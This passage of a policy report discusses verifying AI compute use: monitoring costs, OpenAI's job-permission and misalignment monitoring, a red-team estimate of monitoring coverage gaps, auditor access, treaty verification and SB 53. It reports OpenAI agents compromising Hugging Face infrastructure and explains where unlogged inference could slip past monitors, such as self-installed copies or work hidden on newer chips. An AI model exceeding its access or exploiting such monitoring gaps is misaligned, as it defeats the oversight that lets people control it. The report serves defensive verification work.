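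Collecting the records costs little, as Lei and colleagues' second-by-second recording of a university cluster showed. Investigating what happened costs much more. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the nonprofit METR later investigated. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts and that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI use to analyse them. That is four times the cost of the HAWK attack, so an investigation could easily use more computing than the campaign it was investigating.

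Continuous monitoring of AI behaviour costs even more. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring adds 20% to computing during development. The draft treaty design aims for equipment that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. A compute balance should cost closer to 1%, because it mostly compares numbers that companies already collect and needs a model only for the reruns.

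### What AI companies do now

OpenAI has published the most about central job records. Its *Control Room* describes a system that connects every research inference workload, including the sampling of agents for training and evaluation, and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the serving software checks whether a job still has permission each time the job requests model output. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all such requests. The system covers all research on OpenAI's frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. Services for customers run on a separate architecture.

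A register like this would be very useful for reconciliation, because it covers the research inference that is hardest to match with an ordinary log. But it might not include the engineers' secret copy, because software they installed themselves might never go through the permission check. To find such a copy, OpenAI would still have to compare the register with what its chips were doing.

It probably has much of the data to do so. In another job advertisement, OpenAI seeks someone to build statistical models of GPU utilisation and efficiency across its worldwide fleet. The stated purpose is to plan capacity and save money, but the same models could predict how many hours the logged work should have taken.

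OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers research, internal use and public release separately, and includes close monitoring of how models behave when staff use them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that the models train without internet access and that monitoring automatically stops the job if one gets online. Isolation also helps a verifier a little, since hidden prompts and answers have fewer ways in and out of an isolated cluster. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated monitoring, followed by human review and audits of internal traffic. All of this monitoring looks for bad behaviour in activity that the company can see.

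Outsiders have examined the coverage of OpenAI's monitoring once. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise that aimed, among other things, to estimate what fraction of agents' inference OpenAI monitored. *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives a coverage estimate of roughly 75% to 94% for the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. Any such estimate requires knowing the total amount of inference. The researchers had access to code and documents and interviewed about a dozen staff. An accelerator-hour balance would check the total without depending on what staff know about.

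Outside access to AI companies is growing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will evaluate the company's safeguards, monitoring and model alignment. They will have a secure workspace on site, discussions with employees and a process for resolving disputes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. This gap matters for reconciliation because permission to evaluate a monitoring system doesn't automatically include access to scheduler records or meter data. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a broader system of third-party safety and security audits at the leading companies.

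Treaty verification is further from practical use. The United Nations (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing among the things inspectors could verify today or in the near future. But in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) wrote in December 2026 that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and watching them with inspectors and satellites. The two sources could both be right if inspectors can already count chips but can't yet check what the chips do.

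### What the law requires and what a standard would have to define

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer must track its largest training runs. It doesn't require a developer to account for every accelerator-hour or share its scheduler records with anyone.

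Dean and Larsen would start by putting the allocation disclosures into the SB 53 framework, because the law penalises false statements about it. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, about 0.03% of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's monthly spending on computing. They want to move the disclosures as soon as possible to a channel with more serious liability, such as financial reports.

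Any rule requiring a balance would first have to specify whose computing it covers. The AI Futures Project notes that a company could have another firm generate training data and send back the results. Staff could also run a model on chips that a subsidiary rents. If each firm reported only its own machines, both reports could be accurate while neither auditor saw the whole activity. The rule would also need common definitions of idle time and failed work, or companies could choose the definitions that left the smallest residual.

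The unit of measurement is harder to settle. Dean and Larsen suggest converting all chips into a common measure, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. Suppose a fleet has 50,000 H200s and 50,000 GB300s, and the standard counts each GB300 as 2.5 H200s because of its arithmetic speed. The fleet then totals 175,000 units, and a 1% residual is 1,750 units. At the rates Wccftech gives, that residual could run about 2,450 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents if it were 1,750 H200s, or about 40,000 if it were 700 GB300s. An operator who understood the conversion would hide work on the newer chips, so a standard meant to limit secret inference should weight chips by how much inference they can do.
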